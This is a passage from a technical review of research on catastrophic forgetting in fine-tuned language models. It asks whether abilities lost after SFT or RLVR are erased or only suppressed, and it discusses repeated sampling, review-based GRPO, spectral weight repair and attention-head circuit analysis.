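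They conclude that rotated directions account for both the loss and the recovery. Part of this result follows from the method, though, because if the strengths barely change, resetting all the directions is nearly the same as loading the earlier checkpoint. In the one matrix they compared, the amount of rotation also did not distinguish loss from recovery, since the directions had turned by almost the same angles from the starting model after SFT as after reinforcement learning.

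### Repeated sampling

An ability can also survive as a small chance of success. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that it succeeds at least once in N independent attempts is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts will usually look impossible in an ordinary test, but 1,024 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

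Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per problem before and after GRPO training on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after.

| Benchmark | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 1,024 attempts | Gemma, 1 attempt | Gemma, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
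| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In mathematics, both models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their coverage at 1,024 attempts (the share of problems solved at least once) fell in five of the six comparisons. On BoxNet, the planning task, Qwen's coverage rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's single-attempt accuracy on BoxNet fell, which counts as forgetting, but repeated sampling showed that its coverage almost doubled.

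Higher coverage does not prove that training created an ability. Under the strategy theory, making a rare but valid strategy more common is enough to raise coverage. The GPQA figures are also of little use here, because a model guessing among four options 1,024 times would almost certainly choose the right one at least once.

The falls in mathematics are weaker evidence of lost ability than they appear. Qwen's coverage of AIME 2024 fell because of two questions. In 1,024 attempts at each, the starting model had answered one correctly three times and the other once, while the trained model answered neither. Qwen's rise on AIME 2025 also came from two questions. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a question could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.29% (the upper 95% confidence bound). The sampler also excluded tokens outside the top 95% of probability at each step, so it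 could miss solutions to which the model still assigned some probability.

One programming problem gives stronger evidence of a real change. The task is to compute the sum of all pairwise differences in a list of up to 100,000 numbers, which a program can do quickly if it sorts the list first. Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts before it was trained on mathematics and programming together and in none afterward. Every program the trained model wrote was too slow. The drop is far too large to be chance, but the model may still be able to sort the list. An easy test would be to suggest sorting in the prompt.

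### Problems that RLVR learns and then loses

RLVR can also make a model worse at problems from its own training domain. These losses are not evidence that RLVR damages unrelated skills, but they show how an ability can appear and disappear during training.

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with GRPO on reasoning problems with images. Validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of questions that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. They call this "correct-set turnover".

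One training run regularly revisited problems on which every sampled answer had been correct. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), the new answers were a mix of right and wrong. Chance could explain much of this figure. With eight answers per problem, a model whose success rate stays at 97% will make at least one mistake in about 22% of reviews. Chance could also contribute to the rising count of lost questions, because a model that guesses will eventually get many questions right once and then wrong again.

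In a more informative, controlled comparison, the researchers started from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The delayed group fell further behind as the delay grew, and in the run with a 20-step delay, its performance improved once review began. GRPO can start correcting the model once it again gives both right and wrong answers to a mastered problem.

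Qin and colleagues used this in a method that devotes about 2% of training prompts to review. It raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.3% with ordinary GRPO to 64.1%. Review helped, but the benchmarks also measure new learning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from recovering lost abilities.

Shen and colleagues distinguish problems whose success rate rises and falls from those that the model can no longer solve even occasionally. GRPO can repair the first kind but not the second, because the model produces no correct answers for GRPO to reinforce. They also used SFT to train models on answers from GRPO runs. In five of six settings, models trained on the answers in their original order solved fewer problems within 64 attempts than models trained on them in shuffled order. On programming, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 71.2% of problems with the original order and 77.6%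 with the shuffled order.

Adding earlier successful answers to the ordered training raised coverage in all six settings, by 0.7 to 7.2 points. The stored answers could have retaught the lost solutions, so these gains do not show whether the solutions had been erased. They do mean that SFT may still recover a skill that is too rare for GRPO to recover.

### Repairing the weights

Researchers can also try to undo the damage by editing the trained model. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, used SFT to train Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each. Of 126 scores on other benchmarks, 30 fell by at least three points. For each weight matrix, they decomposed the difference between the trained and starting weights and kept only the components whose singular values were above a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is 2.858 times the median singular value.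 If the singular values are 10, 6, 1.2, 1 and 0.9, the threshold is 3.43 and only the first two components are kept.

On average, this repair reversed 81% of the damage and kept 97% of the accuracy on the target task, so most of the damage was unnecessary for learning the task. But the repair uses the starting model's weights, so the recovered abilities may come from those weights and not from anything that survived in the trained model. Putting back all the starting weights would restore every old skill, including any that training had erased.

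Abro and Tahir keep the strongest part of the weight change, whereas Palit and colleagues remove it, yet both edits recover old abilities. The edits may work on different kinds of damage, since one study tested broad skills and the other single facts. Both edits also move the weights back towards the starting model, so they might restore erased abilities rather than uncover suppressed ones. *HyperRepair* (2026) leaves the trained weights unchanged and adds a small network beside them to recover general abilities, but that network might also be supplying the abilities itself.

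### Which attention heads stay in use

Rojas Nunez and colleagues looked for surviving abilities inside the model. They searched for a circuit, meaning the set of attention heads on which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct relies to answer chemistry questions. For a pair of questions that differ in one respect, such as the molecule, they gave each head h a mask mₕ between 0 and 1 and mixed its activity on the two:

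activity = (1 − mₕ) × activity on the original question + mₕ × activity on the altered question

They then adjusted the masks to make the answer to the altered question as likely as possible while swapping as few heads as they could. The heads that still needed swapping form the circuit. Their measure of damage, "differential circuit vulnerability", compares each head's mask after SFT with its mask after reinforcement learning. A head counts as vulnerable if its SFT mask is lower by more than a set margin.

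The starting model's circuit contained 297 heads, about half of the total. It shrank to roughly 265 after SFT and returned to about 296 after further training with reinforcement learning. In the runs that learned the new task best, the SFT model kept 63.5% of the original circuit after one epoch and 59.0% after two, while the reinforcement-learning model kept 69.8% after one and 72.5% after two. The two methods barely differed when the models had learned little.

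Circuits this large share many heads by chance. Random sets of heads of the same sizes would overlap with the original circuit by about 46% for SFT and 51% for reinforcement learning. The overall overlaps of 52% and 68% are both above chance, but SFT's is only slightly so. Repeating the search on the unchanged starting model would show how much of the difference is noise.

If the measure is reliable, it suggests that some of the circuit was suppressed rather than erased, because reinforcement learning started from the SFT model and brought heads back into use. However, a head that leaves the circuit may still be able to perform its old function, and one that stays may do something different. The researchers also searched for the circuit using chemistry questions, not old tasks.

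### What the tests can establish

If a lost ability returns after a step that could not have supplied the answers, this shows that the ability was suppressed rather than erased. Translating the prompt or sampling repeatedly meets this condition when the model is unlikely to succeed by guessing. Retraining on different facts, as in the biography experiment, also meets it. Recovery after further training on a skill such as arithmetic is harder to interpret, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others. A useful control would be to give the same training to a similar model that never had the skill. If the model that once had the skill learns much faster, it probably retained some of it.

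An ability that researchers fail to recover may still be suppressed rather than erased, because a different prompt, more samples, more training or another method might recover it. Even fully recovering one ability is weak evidence about the others, since a model can suppress some facts while it erases others.

Most of these recovery tests follow SFT, and many concern facts. The largest out-of-domain losses reported after RLVR have not been put through comparable tests. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a vision-language model could no longer count objects after RLVR on medical images. It may have lost the ability to count, or it may only have stopped using the image.
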